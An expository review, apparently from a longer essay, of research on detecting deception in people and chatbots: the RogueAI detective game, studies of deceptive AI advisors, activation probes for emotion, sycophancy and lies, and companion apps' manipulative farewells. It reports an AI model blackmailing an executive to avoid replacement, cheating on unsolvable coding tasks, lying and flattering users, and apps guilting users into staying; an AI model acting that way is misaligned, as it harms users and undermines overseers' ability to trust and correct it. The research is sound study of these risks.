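Hartwig and Bond's 2011 analysis is evidence against this view. They looked at which speakers people disbelieve, not at how people say they spot lies. Using 153 samples of speakers, they calculated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar. The correlation was .28 for averted gaze and only −.15 for the amount of eye contact. The median absolute correlation was .25, so gaze was not an unusually strong cue. People were much more inclined to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (.59) or whose message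 seemed inconsistent or ambivalent (.49), so they evidently don't know how they make these judgments.

To find out where accuracy is lost, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. The judge can't see the lie itself, only cues such as detail, hesitation and tone of voice, much as one sees an object through a lens. A blurred view may be the fault of the cues or of the judge. On one simplifying assumption, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

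$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = R_{\text{lying}} \times R_{\text{judgment}} \times G$$

The first number is how well the cues predict who is lying. The second is how well the same cues predict whom judges disbelieve, which is high if judges use them consistently. The third, *G*, is the match between the two sets of predictions. It would be 1 if judges gave the cues the same relative weight as the best equation does. Hartwig and Bond took the first two numbers from their meta-analysis and the overall accuracy, a correlation of .21 between judgments and the truth, from Bond and DePaulo. They then worked out *G*:

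$$.21 = .36 \times .63 \times .93$$

The first number is the smallest, so weak cues limit accuracy the most. If training gave judges a perfect match, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .36 × .63 = .23. In other fields, the first number averages .80. If cues to lying were that strong, judges with the same habits would reach .80 × .63 × .93 = .47. Hartwig and Bond conclude that making liars behave differently, for instance by asking them to tell their story in reverse order, is more useful than teaching judges what to look for.

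The .93 figure for *G* is an indirect estimate that assumes the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. If they are slightly related, as is usual in other fields, *G* falls to between .73 and .86. Judges would then have some room to improve, but the cues would still be the main problem.

The link with incompetence is also some evidence against the claim that people rarely use the wrong cues. Seeming competent had a correlation of −.02 with actual lying, so the impression that most damages a speaker's credibility appears to be useless for detecting lies. That figure comes from only three samples with 90 speakers, and competence may be an exception. Across 57 cues, the ones that judges relied on most tended to be the ones most closely related to lying. People mostly interpret cues in the right direction but give them too much weight. On average, a cue had a correlation of .25 with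 being judged a liar and only .09 with being one.

These conclusions may not hold for false emotions, because Hartwig and Bond left out every study in which people judged emotions. In an older experiment on posed and spontaneous expressions, judges could say accurately which cues they used, but their accuracy was low because they consistently used some invalid ones. This supports the view that Hartwig and Bond reject. The laughter study also suggests that listeners missed useful information. A statistical model classified 77% of the laughs correctly from their sound, while listeners classified 64% correctly. Listeners tended to believe laughs that were high-pitched and varied in loudness, whereas the model relied mainly on how much of a laugh was breath without voice.

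## When told that one chatbot is lying, can people pick it out?

People do only slightly better than chance at picking out a deceptive chatbot, even when they know that exactly one of the two they are questioning is free to lie. The most direct evidence comes from *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. Players reached a verdict in 415 games and were right in 235 (56.6%).

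### The game

Each player read a short case file about a crime and then questioned two chatbot suspects, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hidden instructions made one chatbot guilty and allowed it to lie, while the other was innocent and had to always tell the truth. The player could type up to four questions to each, and neither chatbot had access to the other's conversation. The player then "shut off" one of them and found out whether it was the guilty one. The instructions told both chatbots to persuade the player to spare them, so the innocent one pleaded too.

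Candussio and colleagues contrast the game with an old riddle in which one guard always lies and another always tells the truth. One clever question solves the riddle, but no such question works in the game because the guilty chatbot could mix lies with true answers.

The game had three cases. Players were right 59.9% of the time about who had sent an insulting email from the festival's account, and 55.4% of the time about who had stolen a university's bank passwords. In the password case, the innocent chatbot also had something to hide. A malfunction had shut it down around the time of the theft, and it was instructed to admit this only if the player asked about that period. In the third case, players had to tell the superhero Sentinel from the villain Omnicron, who was disguised as Sentinel, and they were right only 46.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that a false identity is harder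 to expose than a false fact, but the differences between the cases could be chance (*p* = 0.14). The percentages cover only 322 games because the researchers couldn't identify the case in the rest.

Someone who tossed a coin in all 415 games would get 235 or more right only about once in 250 attempts, so the players probably did pick up something. To compare their score with the one for human lies, we can convert it into sensitivity. When a judge has to choose between two candidates, the formula is

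$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(0.566) \approx 0.24$$

The √2 is there because comparing two chatbots is easier than judging one alone. The result is close to the 0.20 for people judging other people's lies. With this sensitivity, someone who judged one chatbot at a time and had no bias toward either answer would be right about 55% of the time, compared with the usual 54% for human lies. The match is partly luck, since the results of 415 games are compatible with any sensitivity from about 0.07 to 0.41.

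These players had advantages that ordinary users lack. They knew that one of the two chatbots was deceiving them, and they had an honest one for comparison. They also had to accuse one, so truth bias couldn't lead them to believe both.

### What the players tried

The most common strategy was to ask both chatbots nearly the same questions, which players did in 64.8% of games. It made no clear difference to whether they won. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of questions averaged 0.56 in games that players won and 0.52 in games they lost.

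In 37.1% of games the player accused a chatbot outright, such as by saying it was lying. These players were right 50.6% of the time, and the others 60.2%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that people accuse a suspect after they have made up their minds, and that the accusation lets the chatbot produce a convincing denial. They don't report a statistical test of the difference. With about 154 games that included an accusation and 261 that didn't, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 17. Players also chose their own strategies, so those who were already struggling to identify the liar may have been more inclined to accuse.

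Asking about facts didn't help either. Players who brought up details such as timestamps or access logs were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't, a gap that could also easily be due to chance. The players had no independent record to check the answers against. Both chatbots also had instructions never to reveal their role, so players were unlikely to get the kind of confessions that Levine's expert interviewer got from cheating students.

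A few players tried questions like the one that solves the riddle, such as asking what the other chatbot would say. They were right 57.1% of the time, though this covers only about 28 games. Players who used all eight questions did no better, and were right 56.4% of the time.

### How the guilty chatbot differed

The guilty chatbot did write differently from the innocent one. Candussio and colleagues compared 2,269 answers and found that the guilty chatbot's were slightly shorter, averaging 70.7 words against 75.1. It hedged, with words such as *forse* ("perhaps"), in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the innocent one. It also asked the player three times as many questions, 0.36 per answer against 0.12. It used ellipses more often too, but both chatbots used them so rarely that the difference could be chance.

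The researchers then built a classifier, a simple statistical model that weighs these four features to predict which chatbot is guilty. They trained it on four fifths of the games and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every game had been used for testing. It was right 75.6% of the time. Questions back to the player carried the most weight, followed by hedges, and length carried the least. Simply accusing whichever chatbot used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, which is too close to the players' 56.6% to be clearly better.

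Candussio and colleagues conclude that the way the guilty chatbot talked was a reliable sign of its guilt, but that players missed it because they relied on accusations and factual questions, which probe what a suspect claims.

This may be right, but the classifier had a large advantage. It was trained on about 330 games labeled with the correct answer, while a player learned the answer to a game only after giving a verdict. A fairer comparison would be with someone who had studied dozens of finished games with the lying chatbot marked.

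A similar gap exists for human lies, where Hartwig and Bond's equations also outdid human judges. The equations' sensitivity works out at about 0.94 and the RogueAI classifier's at 0.98. The guilty chatbot's wording was therefore about as revealing as a human liar's behaviour, and the players left about as much of the information unused as the human judges did. These results are not evidence that people are especially bad at reading machines.

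The signature may also have come from the instructions rather than from lying itself. In all three cases, the guilty chatbot had instructions to "divert" when the player asked about certain parts of the crime, and asking a question back is an obvious way to divert. The innocent chatbot had instructions to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. A guilty chatbot told to answer every question fully and firmly might have shown few of these signs. The classifier's score comes from the same three cases it trained on, so it doesn't show that the signs would identify a guilty chatbot in a fourth.

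The researchers acknowledge that they treated every answer as independent even though several came from each conversation, so the statistics for the individual features are also weaker than they look. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one may hedge less when it lies or more when it is honest.

### Other experiments on deceptive AI

Researchers mostly use social-deduction games to set language models against each other, so these games provide little evidence about whether people can spot a lying chatbot. In Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest and have to talk their way out of suspicion. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and guess who the mafia were. It guessed less accurately when language models had played than in 28 games between humans. This suggests that models hide their roles well from another model,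 but a human reader might notice different things. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses what models write when they play Werewolf in Chinese, not what people notice.

People judged an AI advisor in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5. For some students, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. The researchers warned them only that the advisor "may not always be correct", but showed them the right answer after each conversation.

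The students noticed the errors. Their average rating of how often the advisor had said something incorrect was 5.6 out of 7 if it had always been wrong at first and 3.0 if it had always been right. But they couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated accidental error (5.7) and an instruction to mislead them (5.9) as both likely, and about equally so, although the advisor did have such an instruction. Recognising that a chatbot is unreliable is therefore much easier than recognising that it has an aim, which is what a user who suspects a strategic display has to do.

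When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 other students and did not tell them the right answers, students found the always-wrong advisor no more deceptive than the always-right one. The always-wrong advisor also persuaded 89% of students on the final question, compared with 90% for the always-right advisor. In a third experiment with 420 students, however, ratings of deceptiveness did depend on whether the advisor had been right, even when nobody revealed the answers.

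Knowing something about the subject also helped. In the first conversation, about a question the students had felt sure of, the advisor persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared when the students had felt unsure.

In a fourth experiment, insincerity may have weakened people's written arguments. Human advisors who had to defend a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it themselves, and 26% of the time if they hadn't. Advisors defending an answer they had rejected may have sounded half-hearted, or they may have had fewer arguments for it.

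*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested 589 people without warning them about deception. Participants rated how true statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI verdict and could then change their rating. GPT-3, an early language model, had written an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. The deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than the honest ones.

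Danry and colleagues measured what participants believed, not whether they could detect deception, and participants learned about the deception only afterwards. But the study shows that deceptive AI text need not have a signature like the one in RogueAI. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, although with only 56 explanations the study could have missed small differences. Participants were less convinced when an explanation didn't logically support its conclusion.

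How confident a reply sounds doesn't separate deceptive replies from honest ones either. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), students labelled 231 replies from language models as deceptive or not and rated how confident each one sounded. The replies they labelled deceptive averaged 7.44 out of 10 for confidence, and the others averaged 7.85. The study gives no accuracy score for the students, because they could read the models' private reasoning and the researchers used their labels as the reference answers.

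In a second task, students saw two deceptive replies to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence them. In 37 of 47 clear choices, they picked the reply the model had rated as easier to defend. The two replies came from differently trained versions of the same model, so other differences between them may also have affected the choices.

### Emotional displays

No published experiment seems to score people on telling an AI's sincere emotional displays from its strategic ones. The tests above all concern facts, arguments or hidden roles. RogueAI's superhero case comes closest, because Omnicron was instructed to use a "calm, friendly, cooperative tone to mask your true intentions", which is a strategic display. But the real Sentinel was also instructed to sound calm and kind, so players couldn't tell the two apart by their friendliness, and nobody asked them to judge it.

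*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied emotional manipulation more directly, through romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds an affectionate relationship by text before asking for money. For a week, participants exchanged messages with a human and a language model, without knowing that either was a machine. They trusted the language model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified it. This doesn't show that they could recognise false warmth, because both partners were following the same instructions to win trust and there was no sincere partner for comparison.

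An experimenter could adapt RogueAI to fill this gap. Two chatbots could read a player's short story, the first told to admire it whatever its quality and the second told to give its real assessment. The player would then have to say whose admiration was strategic. The experimenter could check the second chatbot's assessment by asking the same model about the story in a separate conversation.

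## Could a chatbot's emotional display give itself away?

Leakage requires a hidden state that differs from the display and a channel that the sender doesn't fully control. Language models sometimes meet the first condition. Researchers have found internal states in them that the text doesn't show, and can detect some of these states with high accuracy. It is less clear that language models meet the second condition, because almost everything a user sees comes from the same process that produces the words.

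### What there might be to leak

In the simplest case, the system has no relevant emotional state. Ekman and Friesen's depressed patient looked cheerful while she was miserable, but an app that sends "I need you" only because such messages keep people talking may have no feeling to hide. If so, a user who searches the wording for signs of a hidden feeling won't find any. The evidence of strategy is in the company's data on which replies kept people talking.

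A model may instead have internal representations of emotion that influence what it writes. This doesn't require it to feel anything. A novelist needs some idea of a character's anger to write their next line, and a model that predicts human writing plausibly needs something similar. These representations could match the emotion in the reply or differ from it.

There is the most to detect when the model represents a goal that its emotional display serves. The chatbots that Shen and colleagues told to increase users' dependence must have represented that instruction somehow to act on it. Their internal state therefore included an aim that was absent from their replies.

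### How researchers find an emotion in a model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can average the activations for texts that have some property, such as sadness, and subtract the average for texts that lack it. The result is a direction, *w*. To measure the property in a new text, they calculate how far its activations, *h*, point along *w*. A direction used in this way is a simple probe, meaning a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. Researchers can also change the activations while the model is writing:

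$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive *α* strengthens the property and a negative one suppresses it. This technique, called steering, shows whether the direction influences the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot model that their employer, Anthropic, has since replaced. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and was told not to use the word itself. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns found in neutral conversations, which were unrelated to emotion.

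The resulting "emotion vectors" respond to what a text means, not just to emotional words. In one test, users' messages said they had taken Tylenol and differed only in the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" one less so, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

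Steering with the vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns its company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering, 72% with "desperate" strengthened and none with it suppressed. Strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed their paintings predicted the future, the model normally explained why coincidences seem meaningful. With "loving" strengthened, it called the user's art "a profound gift of presence and love made visible".

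Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is more cautious, saying the evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. But a concept is enough for leakage if it shapes a reply without being obvious in it.

### States that don't show in the text

The clearest example comes from programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly suppressed its "desperate" state, and about 70% of the time when they strongly reinforced it. In one case where they reinforced it, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. Suppressing "calm" led to about as much cheating, but the text filled with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A state can therefore change behaviour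 with or without visible signs. These experiments don't show how often either happens in ordinary use, because the researchers manipulated the states.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a sign of concealed emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and shows another, such as an employee who is desperate after losing a promotion but discusses it calmly. From these dialogues they derived vectors for the hidden emotions. The hidden-anger vector became active when Claude replied calmly to users' insults, but not when it openly disapproved of an injustice that users described. The vector also became active while Claude was drafting its blackmail email in polite, professional language, when the ordinary "angry" vector was low.

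The researchers interpret these vectors as representing an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express, rather than as a detector for hidden anger. Strengthening the vectors had little effect on blackmail, and it should have had more if they represented real internal anger. Similarly, a novelist writing a polite line for a furious character has to keep the character's fury in mind without being furious.

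The ordinary vectors are similarly ambiguous, because they mostly reflect the reply the model is about to write. Their values just before a reply correlated at .87 with their values during it, compared with .59 for values at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight test conversations, including one about 3,000-year-old honey and one where the user complained about a useless answer, so a high value may mean only that a warm reply is coming.

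*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) shows how easily a probe can detect a display of empathy rather than a state behind it. A probe for empathy in a small model, Phi-3-mini, also detected empathy in text that Claude and GPT-4 had written. It had no access to those models' activations, so it can only have been responding to their words.

Training can also change the internal state and the display together. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After training, the representations of "brooding" and "reflective" were more active, and those of "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude listened, the earlier version said it was "honored by your trust" before raising concerns, while the later version raised its concern first. A company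 that rewarded affection could presumably strengthen the internal representation of affection in the same way. The company would have selected the display for its effect, but nothing inside the model would contradict it. An employer gets a similar result by hiring salespeople who like customers.

### Probes for flattery and lies

Researchers have used the same method on sycophancy, which is more agreement or praise than is warranted. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues developed in 2025, which can turn traits such as sycophancy up or down. It adds that such vectors are better at showing whether a trait is present than at measuring how strong it is.

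Inside a model, agreement that flatters the user looks different from agreement that the facts justify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gave models simple problems that they could solve and had users suggest a right or wrong answer. Agreeing with a wrong answer counted as sycophantic, and agreeing with a right one as genuine. In the early layers of one model, the directions for the two were almost identical (a cosine similarity of .99, where 1 means the same direction), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (.07). In the middle layers, probes separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUC above .97 (the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, which is .5 for guessing). Steering could also change either kind with little effect on the other.

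"Yes, that's right" can look the same whether it is genuine or sycophantic, so the activations contain information that the words lack. The probes may partly have detected that the user's claim was false, since that was what made agreement count as sycophantic. The method also doesn't extend easily to compliments, where a user needs to know whether a chatbot that praises their poem is being sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a separate direction for praise but did not try to separate genuine from sycophantic praise, because they had no ground truth.

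The most impressive results concern lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled according to whether the model had said something that it had reason to believe was false. They then tested them on two specially trained models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One of the models had the goal and the other didn't, so the same denial was a lie from one and honest from the other. The best probe had an AUC of .995, and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms:

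$$d' = z(0.94) - z(0.03) \approx 3.4$$

The average for people judging human lies is 0.24. A person who read only these denials would have had nothing to go on.

Even this probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If one denial in a hundred were a lie, then out of 10,000 denials it would catch 94 lies and wrongly flag 297 honest answers, so only 24% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold can miss most of the deception. In Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUC of .979 caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The researchers ran transcripts from several models through one separate model and measured its activations, so the probe had no access to the state of the model that wrote the text.

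How well a probe works also depends heavily on how researchers build it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Different probes worked best for different kinds of deception.

None of these probes specifically detects strategic emotional displays. Hollinsworth and colleagues limited their probes to statements the model believes are false, excluding deceptive intent and misleading truths, so the probes could miss a farewell such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". "I missed you" may be false, but a researcher can't label it a lie without knowing what, if anything, the model represents about its own past feelings.

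### What a user can see

Users don't normally have access to a model's activations, but they can look at its wording, timing, voice (if it has one), any reasoning it displays, and its behavior across conversations.

Training controls wording most directly. Bohacek and colleagues had a model rewrite neutral answers to be progressively more or less sycophantic, giving seven levels. Another model's ratings of sycophancy closely tracked these levels (a correlation of .89). Politeness, hedging and positive sentiment changed only modestly, and length did not rise steadily. Strong flattery is therefore easier to recognise from what a reply endorses than from how polite it sounds. The researchers told the model to exaggerate, so flattery in everyday conversations is probably subtler.

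Visible reasoning is the nearest thing a chatbot has to a poorly controlled channel. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers often avoid training it directly so that it remains informative. In the blackmail test, the email to the executive was polite and deniable, but the reasoning before it contained the plan to use the affair against him. Reading the reasoning doesn't always work, as the "desperate" programmer's calm reasoning shows. The same model produces both the reasoning and the reply, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have repeatedly put training pressure on the reasoning by accident. Many products also show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

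Direct tests of whether timing or synthetic voice reveals a chatbot's strategy are hard to find, so the case against relying on them rests on how the systems work. A person's pause before saying "I love you" may mean something, but a chatbot's pause depends on how much text it has to process or produce and how busy the servers are. An app can also add a delay to make the chatbot seem human. A long pause might show that a model reasoned for a while before it answered, but not what the reasoning was about.

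In many voice products, a separate system reads out text that the language model has already written. The tone can reflect the developer's settings or the words, but not a state of the language model that left no trace in the text. Other systems generate speech directly, so an internal state could in principle affect the tone, but training shapes the tone just as it shapes the words. The laughs that Bryant and colleagues studied differed in breathiness, which depends on how people control their breathing and vocal cords. The breathiness of a synthetic laugh depends on training data and settings, so people who judge it by the cues they use for human voices may hear it as sincere or fake when the sound is evidence of neither.

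Comparing conversations is more promising, because a user can start afresh with a chatbot if its memory is off. Researchers do something similar to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model's answer under pressure as a falsehood if the model gives the opposite answer without the pressure. A user could describe the same plan as their own in one conversation and as a stranger's in another. If the chatbot expresses admiration only when the plan is the user's, the admiration depends on whose plan it is.

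Inconsistency is weaker evidence of a strategic display in a chatbot than in a friend. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two answers may differ by chance. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no evidence of a lasting mood in Claude. Its emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, and a steady mood in a conversation may come from the model repeatedly drawing on earlier text. Emotional effects may last somewhat longer in other models, since *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites work in which brief steering left traces hundreds of tokens later. Perfect consistency proves little either, because a system prompt can make a chatbot profess the same devotion in every conversation.

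### Asking "do you mean that?"

Asking a chatbot whether it means what it says is unlikely to produce a reliable answer, partly because the question can change the state the user is asking about.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to track four states, including happiness and interest, in eight fairly small open models. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every reply, they asked the model in a separate branch of the conversation to rate its state, for example how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". They compared each rating with the probe's score before and after the question. Where ratings and scores had a reliable positive link, the score before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the score after it explained 13.6%.

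Asking a model about its feelings shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of its previous reply shifted the score just as much, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings. Steering the models toward happiness raised their happiness ratings, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But they mostly reflected the model's state while it was answering, and had little to do with its state when it wrote the earlier reply. Larger models were no better at reporting their earlier state, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have.

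A model can also fail to report a state that is strongly affecting its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain" direction to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. At about the strength earlier researchers had used, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials, even when the direction stayed active while they answered.

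Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. When one model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under "pain" and at most 29% under "sadness". After extra training, the smaller models learned to report the state without error on new tasks. The information was therefore available inside the models, but they had not been using it in their answers.

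The models' ordinary writing revealed more than their reports did. An unaltered model recognised the injected emotion when it read the altered models' answers. This is some evidence that an internal state can show in wording, although the reader was a model, not a person. The signs could also be misleading. When one of the altered models completed the phrase "I feel:", it often used words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but never a word for physical pain.

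Self-reports may become more useful as models improve. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* cites a study by Mazeika and colleagues in which more capable models' reports of their feelings agreed better with their choices, including decisions to end conversations. This could mean that these models have better access to their own states, or that training has given them a more coherent character to play. Anthropic warns in its model documentation that such reports may mainly reflect training.

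Training that favoured "I need you" because it kept people talking would probably also favour "Of course I mean it", so a user may learn little by asking the chatbot whether it is sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues do ask a model questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?", but they often supply both "Yes" and "No" themselves and compare the probe's score for each. The questions help them because they can measure the model's activations, while a user sees only its answer.

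### Leaks and habits of style

A useful cue may be a habit of style rather than a leak. A leak depends on the chatbot's hidden state, while a habit of style is how a particular model happens to write in a particular situation. RogueAI's guilty chatbot was instructed to divert, so its hedges and counter-questions could be either. Learning one model's habits can help a user, but those habits may be useless for judging the next version.

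Researchers can test whether an emotional display depends on an internal state by changing that state and keeping everything else the same. Claude's outbursts in capital letters appeared when researchers suppressed "calm", so in that model the outbursts depend on an internal state. The reply that praised the user's prophetic paintings ended with a yellow heart, and the "loving" vector makes heart symbols more likely in general. The Meta model learned affectionate endings such as "Sending Love!" because it was rewarded for collecting users' hearts. The same affectionate sign-off could therefore reflect an internal state in one chatbot and a trained habit in another, and the user would see no difference.

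Findings about internal signals don't always carry over from one model to another either. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on sycophancy about facts and tested them on sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa. In Google's Gemma model, the probes still had an AUC of .87 to .91 on the kind they weren't trained on. In Meta's Llama model, their AUC fell from above .90 to between .61 and .70.

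Even the link between mood and flattery seems to vary. Strengthening "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, but *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for arousal, the intensity of an emotion. On political questions, lowering arousal reduced sycophancy from 78% to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. The studies measured sycophancy differently, which may explain the conflict, but for now neither a calm tone nor an excited one is a reliable sign of flattery. Developers can also remove a cue by training against it, and Anthropic warns that a model trained not to express emotion may learn to hide the underlying state instead of losing it.

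## Do users recognise emotional pressure from companion apps?

Users can notice the crudest kinds of emotional pressure without access to a chatbot's internal state. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people a chatbot that begged the user to stay or refused to let them go, participants rated it as manipulative and were more inclined to quit the app. A milder message did not make them more inclined to quit, although it kept people talking much longer in another experiment.

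The researchers studied goodbyes because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to stop. Users said goodbye in only 23.2% of the conversations the researchers examined from Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 11.5% of those from Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and among some of the longest, more than half included one.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

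De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

Flourish gave no manipulative replies. The other five apps gave them 37.4% of the time on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

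The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics. The most common, at 34%, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it ("I exist solely for you"), and in 20% it demanded an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?"). In 16%, it tried to make the user curious, for instance by mentioning a selfie it had taken and asking if they wanted to see it. The paper calls this tactic "fear of missing out". In 13%, the chatbot acted as if the user needed its permission to go, for instance by describing itself grabbing their arm. In 3%, it carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

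Some of these replies may reflect the character rather than the app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because that is his role. Chai's low rate is surprising, given its system for picking replies that keep users writing, but the researchers reached it through a programming interface that may not have used the same system. The users were simulated and had exchanged only four messages with each companion, so the apps may respond differently to people who have used them for months.

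### Why people stay

In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They then chose one of three goodbyes, and the researchers randomly varied Jessie's reply. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. On average, they sent 0.23 more messages after a neutral goodbye from Jessie, 0.93 after the plea of need ("Please don't leave, I need you!"), and 3.60 after the curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing").

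The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×", which doesn't match the plain ratios in its results. Compared with the neutral group, people who got the hook sent about 16 times as many messages, wrote 7 times as many words and stayed 6 times as long. The paper's figures of 14, 6 and 5 do fit the increase over the neutral group. For messages, this is

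$$\frac{3.60-0.23}{0.23}\approx 14.7$$

Either way, the ratio is large mainly because the neutral group wrote almost nothing. The hook gained Jessie about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of that gain comes from the hook's format, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to wait for it and usually asks what it is.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Compared with a neutral goodbye, it made people more curious but didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

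In the main experiment, anger also helped to explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics tested, but not why they stayed longer. This suggests that angry participants wrote a short retort and left. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt did not help to explain either result, although several of the chatbot's messages seem designed to make people feel guilty. The researchers had expected this, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they have only just met.

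The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely and 15% objected. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person reassured the pleading chatbot, Jessie, by writing "You have been more than enough". Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

These replies don't reliably show whether people recognised the pressure. A polite participant may have believed that Jessie minded, or may have been polite out of habit. An angry participant probably noticed the pressure, but the experiment counted both insults and fond replies as engagement.

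### Which tactics people resent

De Freitas and colleagues measured recognition more directly by showing 1,137 people a short written exchange with a companion from an invented company. The user says "I'm going to head off now", and the chatbot either uses one of the five tactics or replies "Okay. That's all for now". Participants rated how manipulative the reply was. They also answered questions about four kinds of backlash: whether they would quit the app, whether they would criticise it to others, whether the company was legally liable and whether it deserved to be sued.

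Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but not all of them provoked a backlash. The messages and seconds in the table come from the experiment with Jessie, and the two ratings come from the written exchanges.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit (0–100) | Wish to criticise the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
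| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Plea of need | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

The plea of need and the physical restraint raised all four kinds of backlash. The demand for an answer made people more inclined to quit and criticise the app, but no more inclined to hold the company legally liable. "You're leaving already?" raised only perceived liability, which could easily be chance because it was one of twenty comparisons. The curiosity hook kept people talking by far the most effectively and raised none of the four.

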